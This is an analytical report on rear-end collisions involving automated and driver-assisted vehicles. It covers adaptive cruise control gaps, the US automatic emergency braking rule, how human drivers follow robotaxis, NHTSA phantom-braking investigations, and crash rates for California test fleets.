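Adaptive cruise control holds the time gap the driver selects, so it lengthens following distances only for people who would otherwise follow more closely. A 1.5-second setting increases the gap for a driver who usually follows at 0.8 seconds but shortens it for one who usually leaves 2.5 seconds.

How hard the system can brake matters as much as the gap it keeps. Suppose a car at 30 m/s starts to slow half a second after the vehicle ahead and brakes at 3.5 m/s², roughly the limit in ISO's 2010 standard. The next table gives the hardest stop by the vehicle ahead that the car can handle without help from the driver or automatic emergency braking.

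| Gap setting | Distance at 30 m/s | Hardest braking by the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 24 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 2.2 s | 66 m | 5.8 m/s² |

Even the shortest setting is enough for nearly all everyday braking, but no setting in the table is enough for a 7 m/s² stop. The 2018 edition of the standard also does not require the system to react to stationary vehicles, which are the ones drivers most often hit.

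Drivers may also change their behaviour in ways that offset the benefit. When the car manages its own speed, a driver has less reason to watch the vehicle ahead and may look away for longer, which is dangerous in hard stops that the system cannot handle. Some may choose a higher speed than they would hold with the pedal, and so need more room to stop for a stationary queue.

PARTS did not estimate an effect for adaptive cruise control, so its studies cannot be used to determine how these effects balance out. Its closest result is for lane centering, which steers the car within its lane and, combined with adaptive cruise control, makes up partial automation, or Level 2. For single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road, PARTS estimated a reduction of 5.3 percent for cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance, and 4.4 percent for cars that also had lane centering. For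 crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2 and 10.6 percent. The intervals overlap heavily, so lane centering added no clear benefit, though maintaining a following distance would not prevent crashes of this kind.

*Automatic Emergency Braking Has Cut Rear End Crashes In Half* (2025), an article about the PARTS results on the car news site Ford Authority, mentions another recent study in which partial automation did not reduce crashes. This is a second-hand summary, but the finding is plausible because cars with partial automation generally also have automatic emergency braking, which already prevents many of the collisions that maintaining a following distance might have prevented.

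Comparing cars with and without adaptive cruise control can also miss a real benefit. If drivers used the feature for 10 percent of their miles, and it cut rear-end collisions by 20 percent during those miles, the cars would have only about 2 percent fewer rear-end collisions overall. Even with more than 11,000 collisions, the PARTS mileage study had a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not distinguish a benefit of that size from no benefit.

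A finding of little or no effect is therefore weak evidence that longer gaps fail to prevent collisions. It is better evidence that selling cars with adaptive cruise control has not reduced crashes as much as automatic braking has. To test the effect of longer gaps, a study would need to record when the system was on, which gap setting the driver chose and how many miles the car covered at that setting. PARTS lists following distance and speed among the behaviours it could study with data sent from cars.

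### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, says in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that almost all light vehicles already have the system as standard. The rule's main effect is therefore to require better performance from it.

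Congress ordered the automatic braking rule, FMVSS 127, in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

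In track tests for AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), three of four recent cars avoided a dummy car at 45 mph, but none of those three did so at 55 mph.

The difficulty grows quickly with speed. Braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs 29 m to stop from 45 mph and 55 m from 62 mph. To avoid hitting a stationary car, it must therefore start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit the car at 45 mph, and two seconds before at 62 mph. With two seconds left, an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the car. A system that brakes early enough to pass the test at 62 mph is therefore more likely to brake unnecessarily, possibly with another car close behind.

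Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024. In its Federal Register response, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, asked a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the rule. The court put the case on hold at the end of February at the government's request, and according to Harris and colleagues it was still on hold in April 2026.

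On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

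The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), by its president, Cathy Chase. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group as calling it an "unnecessary delay". The group finds the decision confusing because the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

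### When the human-driven car is the one behind

Automatic braking protects the people in the car ahead as well as those in the car that has it. This matters for a robotaxi, which can control its distance to the vehicle ahead but not how closely the driver behind follows.

Red light cameras reduce dangerous side-on crashes, but they also make some drivers stop suddenly and get hit from behind. According to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), the spread of automatic braking reduces this side effect. The underlying study, *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras* (2025), estimated the effect of automatic braking from crashes at traffic signals in 19 states. It combined this estimate with 35 earlier studies of the cameras, for fleets in which 28, 51, 95 or 100 percent of vehicles had the system.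 A driver behind a car that stops for a camera faces much the same problem as one behind a robotaxi that stops sooner than expected.

How much the system helps depends on speed. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² while the following driver looks away throughout. The following car's system also brakes at 7 m/s², starting when the time to collision falls to two seconds.

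| Speed of both cars | Time gap | Impact speed without automatic braking | Impact speed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 1.5 s | 15.0 m/s | No impact |
| 15 m/s | 0.7 s | 12.1 m/s | No impact, less than 1 m to spare |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 1.5 s | 25.1 m/s | 14.7 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 0.7 s | 17.1 m/s | 8.1 m/s |

Real systems use more complicated triggers, but the pattern should hold. On city streets, where most robotaxis drive, automatic braking can prevent a collision even when a tailgating driver is not looking. At motorway speed it makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it, so the driver still has to notice the car ahead slowing down. The system also does nothing about steady tailgating, because time to collision does not detect it.

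If automatic braking halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead, equipping 28 percent of cars on the road would prevent about 14 percent of these collisions, and equipping 95 percent would prevent nearly half. As more cars have it, robotaxis will be hit from behind less often even if their own driving doesn't change. Human-driven cars will benefit in the same way, so comparisons between robotaxis and human-driven cars should use crash rates from the same years and streets.

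## How human drivers behave behind a cautious automated vehicle

The long gap an automated vehicle keeps ahead of it can also protect the driver behind, because the extra room lets the vehicle slow gently when traffic stops.

### Three cars in a line

Three cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when the first brakes at 7 m/s² and stops after 16 m. The middle car is automated and follows 2.5 seconds (37.5 m) behind the first. It reacts in half a second, during which it covers 7.5 m. That leaves 46 m to stop, so it needs to brake at only about 2.4 m/s².

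Suppose a human drives the middle car, following 1.0 second back and taking 1.0 second to react. The driver travels 15 m, the whole gap, before braking and then has to brake as hard as the first car, at 7 m/s².

A tailgater follows the middle car at a time gap of 0.8 seconds, or 12 m, and starts braking 1.5 seconds after it does. If the middle car is automated, the tailgater has about 36 m left to stop in and needs to brake at 3.2 m/s². If a human is driving it, the tailgater has less than 6 m left and would need to brake at about 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. A tailgater who brakes at 7 m/s² hits the human-driven car at 10.5 m/s (23 mph).

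These values are chosen for illustration. The example changes the middle car's gap and its reaction time together, and the next table separates them.

| Middle car's time gap | Middle car's reaction time | Braking the middle car needs | Braking the tailgater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.4 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.9 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 4.8 m/s² | 8.6 m/s² |
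| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 7.0 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

If the automated vehicle reacts quickly but doesn't keep a long gap, the tailgater still has to brake at 8.6 m/s², more than in a hard stop. With the long gap alone, the tailgater needs only 4.0 m/s². Reacting early may help a lot to avoid hitting the car ahead, but the gap seems to matter more for protecting the car behind, at least with these numbers.

The long gap also gives the tailgater more time to react. A tailgater who can brake at 7 m/s² has about 2.5 seconds to start braking behind the automated car, but only 0.8 seconds behind the human driver. Gentle braking is harder to see than hard braking, but at a distance of 12 m an attentive driver could detect braking of even 2.4 m/s² within about 0.2 seconds.

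This protection depends on the automated vehicle using its longer gap to brake more gently. If it brakes at 7 m/s² despite its 2.5-second gap, the tailgater again must brake at 20 m/s² to avoid a collision. A real automated vehicle may also brake harder at first than the example assumes, because it may not yet be clear whether the vehicle ahead will stop completely.

Human drivers seem to leave less room ahead when someone is tailgating them, which is when they need it most. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) compared 1,024 highway events in which someone was tailgating the driver with 465 in which the vehicle behind left more room. The tailgated drivers kept a shorter distance to the vehicle ahead. Congestion may explain some of this difference, since it shortens both gaps. Designers could instead program an automated vehicle to drop back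 from the car ahead when someone closes up behind.

### Stops that the driver behind does not expect

A long front gap does not help the driver behind if the automated vehicle brakes for something other than a vehicle ahead. If it slows from 15 m/s to a stop at 3 m/s² on a clear road, the same tailgater must brake at 4.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 5 m/s², UN Regulation 157's threshold for an emergency manoeuvre, the tailgater must brake at 9.4 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit of most cars. Drivers also react later when they can see no reason for the car ahead to slow.

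Drivers can easily misjudge the car in front at a stop sign. Many people roll through when the junction looks clear, and a driver waiting second in line often watches the cross traffic and assumes that the car in front has gone. An automated vehicle that stops completely, or sets off and then stops again to give way to a cyclist, is more likely to still be there when the driver behind moves forward.

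Hesitation at traffic lights can have the same effect. Autoware waits about two seconds before following the vehicle ahead, which is at the slow end of the 0.8 to 2.0 seconds that *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* treats as normal. Suppose a driver is stopped 2 m behind such a car. Watching the light, the driver sets off after one second and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The automated car sets off a second later at the same rate. The driver hits it 1.8 seconds after setting off, at a relative speed of about 3 mph. Few people would report that bump to the police, but until mid-2025 a company had to report it to the federal government. Commercial robotaxis may well set off sooner than Autoware.

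A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane, whether to pick up a passenger or because it has broken down, becomes a stationary obstacle, the hardest case for a driver coming up behind. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise, covers cars stranded on the road. The agency concluded that the risk depended heavily on the car's location and visibility, noting that its hazard lights came on automatically. None of the stranded cars it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

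The remaining mechanism is braking for something that is not there or is not a threat, which drivers of cars with driver assistance call phantom braking.

### Federal investigations of unexpected braking

NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking in vehicles from Cruise, Zoox and Tesla:

| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Automated | Automated | Driver assistance |
| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
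| Opened | December 2022 | May 2024 | February 2022 |
| Closed | August 2024 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Crashes linked to the braking | 10 | 4 | None |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 | None |
| Outcome | Software recall | Software recall | No recall |

The Cruise investigation began with three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car, with a safety driver aboard, braked hard because another road user was coming up quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of such braking: the software could wrongly predict the path of a close follower, the sensors could lose precision because the follower was so near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower. With either of the first two causes, the car braked because someone was close behind, when braking was about the worst response.

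NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. The events included all braking above certain thresholds, whether justified or not, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Cruise disagreed with the conclusion and said it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation. It identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. Cruise also said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Neither its recall report nor NHTSA's summary includes the figures for human drivers, although NHTSA also collected information from five other operators.

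Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had a similar problem. The investigation followed two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the vehicles might brake hard unexpectedly when, for example, a motorcyclist approaches rapidly from behind or a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links the braking to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user (someone with no vehicle body around them, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist). Zoox did not have to report one of the four under the Standing General Order, so crash counts based on the Order can leave out relevant events. The company had updated the software on all its affected vehicles by November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

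Both investigations involve motorcyclists, probably in part because a collision that would only dent a car can injure a rider. Investigators are also more likely to notice crashes that cause injuries. Drivers may have hit the same vehicles in milder collisions that NHTSA did not pursue.

Tesla's case concerned 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars with driver assistance switched on. NHTSA or Tesla received about 25,900 reports, most of which described the car slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing in the lane ahead. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) identified no collisions and notes that reports had fallen to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The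 agency closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

The time following drivers had to react helps explain the absence of crashes. Losing 15 mph over two seconds is an average deceleration of 3.4 m/s². A driver one second behind at 30 m/s who does nothing for those two seconds closes 6.7 m of the 30 m gap and still has 3.5 seconds before contact. Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, which a driverless car has nobody on board to do.

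NHTSA did not calculate crashes per mile in any of these cases. The cases show that unexpected braking can lead to an automated vehicle being hit from behind, but not how much it adds to the total.

### Do people follow automated vehicles more closely?

Researchers have found that some drivers hang back from an automated vehicle, perhaps because they do not trust it, while others follow it more closely, perhaps because they expect it to drive smoothly.

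Several of the studies measure time headway, which normally runs from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. It is therefore longer than the time gap, by about a third of a second for a 5 m car at 15 m/s.

*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) summarises much of the earlier work. The table gives its figures for three studies: Wen, Cui and Jian (2022); de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023); and Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022). In the two simulator studies, the headways come from driving among automated vehicles, not always directly behind one.

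| Study | Setting | Could drivers recognise the automated vehicles? | Headway with automated vehicles | Headway with human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Waymo street recordings | Probably | 2.23 s | 2.38 s |
| de Zwart and colleagues | Simulator | No | 1.35 s | 2.09 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, main highway | Simulator | No | 3.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, on-ramps | Simulator | No | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |

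In the de Zwart study, the simulated automated vehicles left shorter headways than the human-driven vehicles around them, and participants also left shorter headways. In the other study, the automated vehicles left longer gaps, and participants on the main highway lengthened theirs. People may copy the spacing they see, in which case cautious robotaxis could make the drivers around them more cautious. The on-ramp result contradicts this explanation, but the right-hand lane was more congested there, which may have pushed participants closer together.

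On real streets the difference is small. Wen and colleagues found that people followed Waymo's cars 0.15 seconds more closely than they followed other drivers. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, found no significant difference in the same Waymo dataset. One set of pairs that researchers extracted from the data has only 274 cases of a human driver following the automated car, compared with 1,032 of a human following another human, so small changes in method can easily change the result.

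The drivers in these recordings could probably tell that they were following an automated vehicle, though nobody asked them whether they had noticed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes Waymo's Jaguars and Lyft's test cars, which were used to collect the other large public dataset, as visually distinct from ordinary vehicles. Lyft's Ford Fusions carried sensors on the roof and bumpers.

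A shorter headway does not prove that people treat automated vehicles differently. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the Lyft data to test three other explanations: traffic conditions differed between the two kinds of recording, the automated cars varied their speed less, and their driving style differed in other ways. All three contributed to the shorter headways. For example, drivers can follow a steady leader more closely without feeling rushed. If steady driving is the reason, the shorter gap is less dangerous than it looks, unless the automated vehicle does something sudden.

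*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020) had ten people follow an automated car that they either could or could not recognise as automated, at speeds up to 60 km/h. According to Reddy and colleagues, those who believed in the technology followed the recognisable car more closely, while sceptics stayed farther back. When people could not tell that the car was automated, their following behaviour did not change. An average across believers and sceptics could therefore show no effect even if individual drivers reacted strongly.

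Researchers have also described one experiment in opposite ways. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* used an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University. Alhuraish and colleagues report that it found shorter headways and more variable speeds behind the automated car. But a 2021 reanalysis by Mahdinia and colleagues, as Reddy and colleagues report it, found that followers' speeds were 18.8 percent less volatile and their accelerations 23.5 percent less volatile. Participants could not recognise the automated driving, so the differences came from how the leader moved.

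### Appearance and driving style

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how an automated car looks from the effect of how it drives. In a simulator, 47 people drove four scenarios that combined an automated or ordinary appearance with an automated or human driving style. Cars with the automated style kept strictly to the speed limit and held constant headways. Participants met these vehicles at on-ramps and junctions, then followed one along a single-lane road for about six minutes. The car they followed moved the same way in every scenario, so any effect of driving style at this stage had to come from what participants had learned earlier.

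The researchers then fitted a standard car-following model to each drive to estimate the time gap the driver considered safe and the distance the driver left at a standstill. People stopped about 1.5 m closer to a car that looked automated. In one of the two versions of the model, those who trusted automated vehicles more stopped even closer.

The safe time gap was 0.45 seconds shorter when the car both looked and had driven like an automated one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even the standstill effect was modest. It was smaller than the effect of getting used to the simulator, which led participants to stop about 2.5 m closer on their second drive than on their first. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios to balance out this practice effect.

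Age also affected following distance more than the type of car ahead did. Drivers over 70 left about 4 m more space than the youngest group when stopped, and about one second more when moving.

Large automated vehicles may be a different case. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a virtual-reality simulator among automated trucks. As the trucks' share of traffic rose from 20 to 80 percent, the share of following time that participants spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. This happened because participants kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the share of following time they spent behind a truck rose from 8 to 48 percent, not because they had become more careful in general.

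The experiment cannot show whether people kept their distance because the vehicle was automated or because it was large. By contrast, earlier studies of real roads cited by Chen and colleagues found that drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. Virtual-reality headsets also tend to make distances look shorter than they are, so participants may have dropped back to compensate. Differences between individual drivers accounted for at least half of the variation in the main results.

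In the three-car example, differences like these would not cancel the benefit of a long front gap. If the tailgater behind the cautious automated car follows 0.15 seconds closer, at 0.65 seconds, the required braking rises only from 3.2 to 3.4 m/s². If the tailgater follows 0.45 seconds closer, the required braking rises to 5.1 m/s², which is hard but possible.

### Impatience and overtaking

There is little direct evidence that drivers stuck behind robotaxis lose patience, though it would be natural if they did. Passengers complain that robotaxis are slow and that other drivers cut them off.

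In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 18 people in the Netherlands drove their own cars on a controlled course. They met an ordinary car and one that appeared to be automated but had a hidden human driver (a Wizard of Oz test). They accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car as it approached, and kept a shorter headway after overtaking it, than they did with the ordinary car.

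A driver who merges closely in front of an automated vehicle can also endanger the car behind it. Alhuraish and colleagues replay one recorded merge in front of a Waymo car. The merging driver entered 7.6 m ahead of the robotaxi and then braked. The gap shrank to 5 m, with a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, before the robotaxi slowed and restored its margin. A tailgater behind the robotaxi would have had to react to that braking. The case was unusual, because drivers who merged in front of Waymo cars were usually pulling away.

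Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that if a vehicle always gives way, others gain by taking the space. Drivers who act on this calculation, rather than out of impatience, would continue to do so even if robotaxis drove faster. Neither study measured drivers' moods, so their results cannot distinguish the two motives.

Participants in Reddy and colleagues' simulator study could not overtake, and behind a car that looked automated their estimated preferred speed was about 6 km/h lower in one version of the model, with no clear change in the other. This is some evidence against impatience, since an impatient driver would presumably want to go faster. But the estimate partly reflects errors elsewhere in the model, as the researchers acknowledge, and people in a laboratory seldom have a reason to hurry.

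Some rear-end collisions may plausibly happen because frustrated drivers tailgate robotaxis, but the share has not been measured. Researchers could test this explanation by recording the gap drivers leave behind robotaxis before and after a delay, such as a long wait at a junction, and comparing it with the gap behind human-driven cars delayed for as long.

### Helping the driver behind

The most direct remedy is for the automated vehicle to brake less suddenly. If it is travelling at 15 m/s and starts slowing 75 m before a red light instead of 37.5 m, it can brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². The tailgater from the earlier example then has to brake at 1.7 m/s² instead of 4.2 m/s². This works for stops that the vehicle can foresee, such as lights, stop signs and queues, and it makes the trip slightly longer.

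Cruise and Zoox both changed their software to reduce unnecessary braking, and each gave NHTSA data to support the change. But a vehicle that brakes less readily for doubtful objects will sometimes brake too late for a real one. A pedestrian is much more vulnerable than the occupants of a car struck from behind at city speeds, so designers have good reason to accept some unnecessary braking. They can reduce the risk of a rear-end collision by taking account of following traffic, for instance by slowing gently while the sensors gather more evidence. This approach can also go wrong, as the faults that led to the Cruise recall arose partly in how the software handled close followers.

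Ordinary brake lights do not show the following driver how hard the car ahead is braking, but other rear signals could. UN rules allow brake lights to flash rapidly when a car brakes at 6 m/s² or more from above 50 km/h, while American rules generally require them to stay steady. A flashing light would not help in most of the cases discussed here, because the braking in the first three-car example is far too gentle to trigger it and many robotaxi trips are on streets where traffic moves at less than 50 km/h.

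An automated vehicle could also switch on its brake lights as soon as it plans to stop, before the brakes take hold. Half a second of warning would, at best, cut the tailgater's reaction time from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds. If the automated vehicle braked at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s, the tailgater would then need to brake at 5.8 m/s² instead of 9.4 m/s² to avoid a collision. The warning would not help a driver who is looking at a phone. It would also become less useful if the lights often came on without a stop following, as they already do in stop-and-go traffic.

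Marker lamps would show that a vehicle is driving itself. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission to fit turquoise ones to cars in California and Nevada. The lamps might prepare the driver behind for complete stops and slow starts. Car-following experiments suggest that they would also affect the distance people keep, since people stopped closer to a car that looked automated, and believers in the technology followed it more closely while sceptics dropped back. None of the experiments tested a lamp or counted crashes. A lamp would add little to robotaxis, which drivers can already recognise by their prominent roof sensors, but would make more difference on a privately owned automated car that otherwise looks like any other.

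## Test fleets with safety drivers: struck from behind, 2009 to 2020

Automated cars got their reputation for being hit from behind from test fleets in California, which ran with trained safety drivers until the pandemic halted testing in March 2020. The cars were prototypes running early software. They covered about seven million miles in automated mode, a seventh of what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of 2024. Their crash rates are therefore a poor guide to those of today's robotaxis.

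### What California made companies report

Companies have tested automated cars on public roads since 2009, but outsiders had few records of the crashes until California began to require reports. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, in force since September 2014, gives a company 10 days to report any collision on a public road that damages property or injures or kills someone. The rule sets no minimum amount of damage. Google even reported some contacts that left no mark on either vehicle.

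The report form shows whether the car was driving itself and whether it was moving or stopped, and the company adds a description. Companies also had to report each test car's automated miles every year, so researchers could calculate crashes per mile. California's motor vehicle department had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

Most of the early reports describe low-speed collisions. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* draws on 14 crashes in 2.1 million automated miles up to August 2016, all involving Google's project, which became Waymo that year. On average, the automated car was moving at 0.23 mph and the other vehicle at 7.54 mph. In nine of the 14 crashes, another driver hit a stationary test car from behind.

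### The first crash rates

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, counted 11 crashes in 1.2 million automated miles. Google's cars drove 99 percent of those miles and were involved in all 11 crashes. Eight were rear-end collisions, and the automated car was not at fault in any of the 11.

The automated cars were in 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for human drivers in police records. Schoettle and Sivak raised the human figure to 4.1 to allow for unreported crashes. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 4.5 to 16.3 for the automated cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers. Because these overlapped slightly, Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that the automated cars had the lower crash rate.

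Google then commissioned a study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016), which compared only crashes of similar severity. The automated cars had 3.2 of the more serious crashes per million miles, and human drivers had an estimated 4.2. But the automated cars' rate was based on four crashes, too few to establish which rate was lower.

Both comparisons covered crashes of every type. Neither measured how often other drivers hit automated cars from behind.

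### A high share of few crashes

The most widely repeated figure was the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found a share of 62 percent in the first 26 reports, about twice the usual 30 percent for ordinary cars. Only one test vehicle had run into the car ahead, and a human was driving it at the time.

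Some later figures also include crashes in which a human was driving the test car. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, classed 61 percent of collisions up to March 2020 as rear-end, but the test cars were in automated mode in only 54 percent of the crashes in the data.

Favarò and colleagues thought the automated cars were avoiding most other kinds of crash, which would raise the share of rear-end collisions even if their rate per mile stayed the same.

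*Rage against the machine?* (Teoh and Kidd, 2017) compared Google's cars with drivers in the SHRP 2 naturalistic study, which includes unreported crashes. The table uses its rates as reported in Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (2021).

| Crashes per million miles | Google's automated cars | SHRP 2 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 9.7 | 27.6 |
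| Struck from behind | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| All other crashes (by subtraction) | 2.6 | 24.9 |
| Struck from behind, as a share of all crashes | 73% | 10% |

If other drivers had hit Google's cars from behind only 2.7 times per million miles, these collisions would still have made up 51 percent of the cars' crashes, so most of the difference in share comes from Google's cars having fewer crashes of other kinds. The comparison probably overstates how many fewer they had, because the SHRP 2 total includes some kerb strikes that a company would not have to report if they did no damage.

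The struck-from-behind rate was still 2.6 times as high for Google's cars as in SHRP 2, and the intervals (3.9 to 11.9 for Google, 2.1 to 3.3 for SHRP 2) do not overlap. Favarò and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete, since other drivers also seem to have hit these cars more often per mile.

### Goodall's comparison

Teoh and Kidd studied one company and used the raw SHRP 2 data, in which young and old drivers are over-represented. Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, extended the comparison to every company testing in California. He read 256 reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and found 122 collisions in which someone hit a test car from behind while the car was driving itself or just after its safety driver took over.

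Goodall's human baseline was 33.6 million miles of SHRP 2 driving, adjusted for age. Drivers aged 16 to 24 were 37 percent of the participants but only 12 percent of licensed Americans, so he multiplied their crashes and miles by 0.32. He multiplied those of drivers aged 40 to 54 by 2.33. He also counted cases in which the participant was struck from behind after another impact, such as hitting the car ahead.

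| | Struck from behind, per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated test cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human drivers, business or industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

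Test vehicles were struck from behind about 4.8 times as often as human drivers, at 17.2 versus 3.6 times per million miles. But the human figure includes country roads and residential streets, where drivers are rarely hit from behind, while companies tested mostly in areas with shops, offices and traffic lights. In SHRP 2, the rate was 0.6 per million miles on moderately built-up residential streets and 1.5 on interstates and similar highways without traffic signals.

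Analysts had classified the surroundings from video, and Goodall estimated the miles driven in each setting from randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. He puts Waymo's rate at 1.4 times the human rate in business and industrial areas, which resemble the commercial streets where Waymo tested, and calls the difference not statistically significant. The result is borderline, since a rough test on his counts gives about an 8 percent probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

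Cruise is harder to judge. Its cars were struck from behind at more than six times the human rate for urban areas, but that human rate rests on about five crashes after weighting. Goodall also thinks the SHRP 2 streets were less dense than downtown San Francisco, where Cruise's chief executive had said its cars had 39 times as many interactions as in suburban Phoenix. Heavy traffic could explain much of the excess, but nobody had a count of human drivers' minor crashes on the same streets to test this.

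Rates did not clearly fall over the years for Cruise, Waymo or the whole group either. Better software may not have affected the drivers behind, or companies may have moved to harder streets as their cars improved.

### Crashes just after a handover

In 18 of the 122 collisions Goodall studied, the safety driver had taken control shortly before the impact. Companies could record such crashes as manual driving, so a study that relied on the form alone would miss any recorded that way. Goodall included them because the car was often stationary from the handover until the impact, and in those cases the safety driver can hardly have caused the collision. Schoettle and Sivak had likewise included two such crashes in 2015.

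In some crashes, the safety driver may have contributed by braking harder than the software. In August 2015, a Google Lexus began to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the safety driver braked harder. A motorist changing lanes then hit the Lexus from behind, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Accidents Show Computers are Superior Drivers* (2015). The software's gentler braking might have left the motorist more room.

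Without the 18 handover crashes, the overall rate falls from 17.2 to 14.5, still four times the human average. Waymo's rate hardly changes, at 10.2, but Cruise's falls from 43.6 to 33.1. Judging from these rates, about 16 of the 18 crashes were Cruise's.

### Stopped or moving

Goodall then separated collisions in which the test car was moving from those in which it had stopped. He reasoned that if automated cars braked too sharply, drivers should hit them more often while they were still moving. If the cars stopped at times or places other drivers did not expect, more collisions should happen after they had stopped.

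| Struck from behind, per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| All automated test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Human drivers, business or industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |

The rates of being struck from behind while moving do not differ significantly, but the rates while stopped do. For stopped cars, the top of the interval for urban drivers, 5.4, is below the bottom of the interval for the automated cars, 6.7. Goodall concluded that if the automated cars' behaviour contributed, it was probably through when and where they stopped, not how hard they braked.

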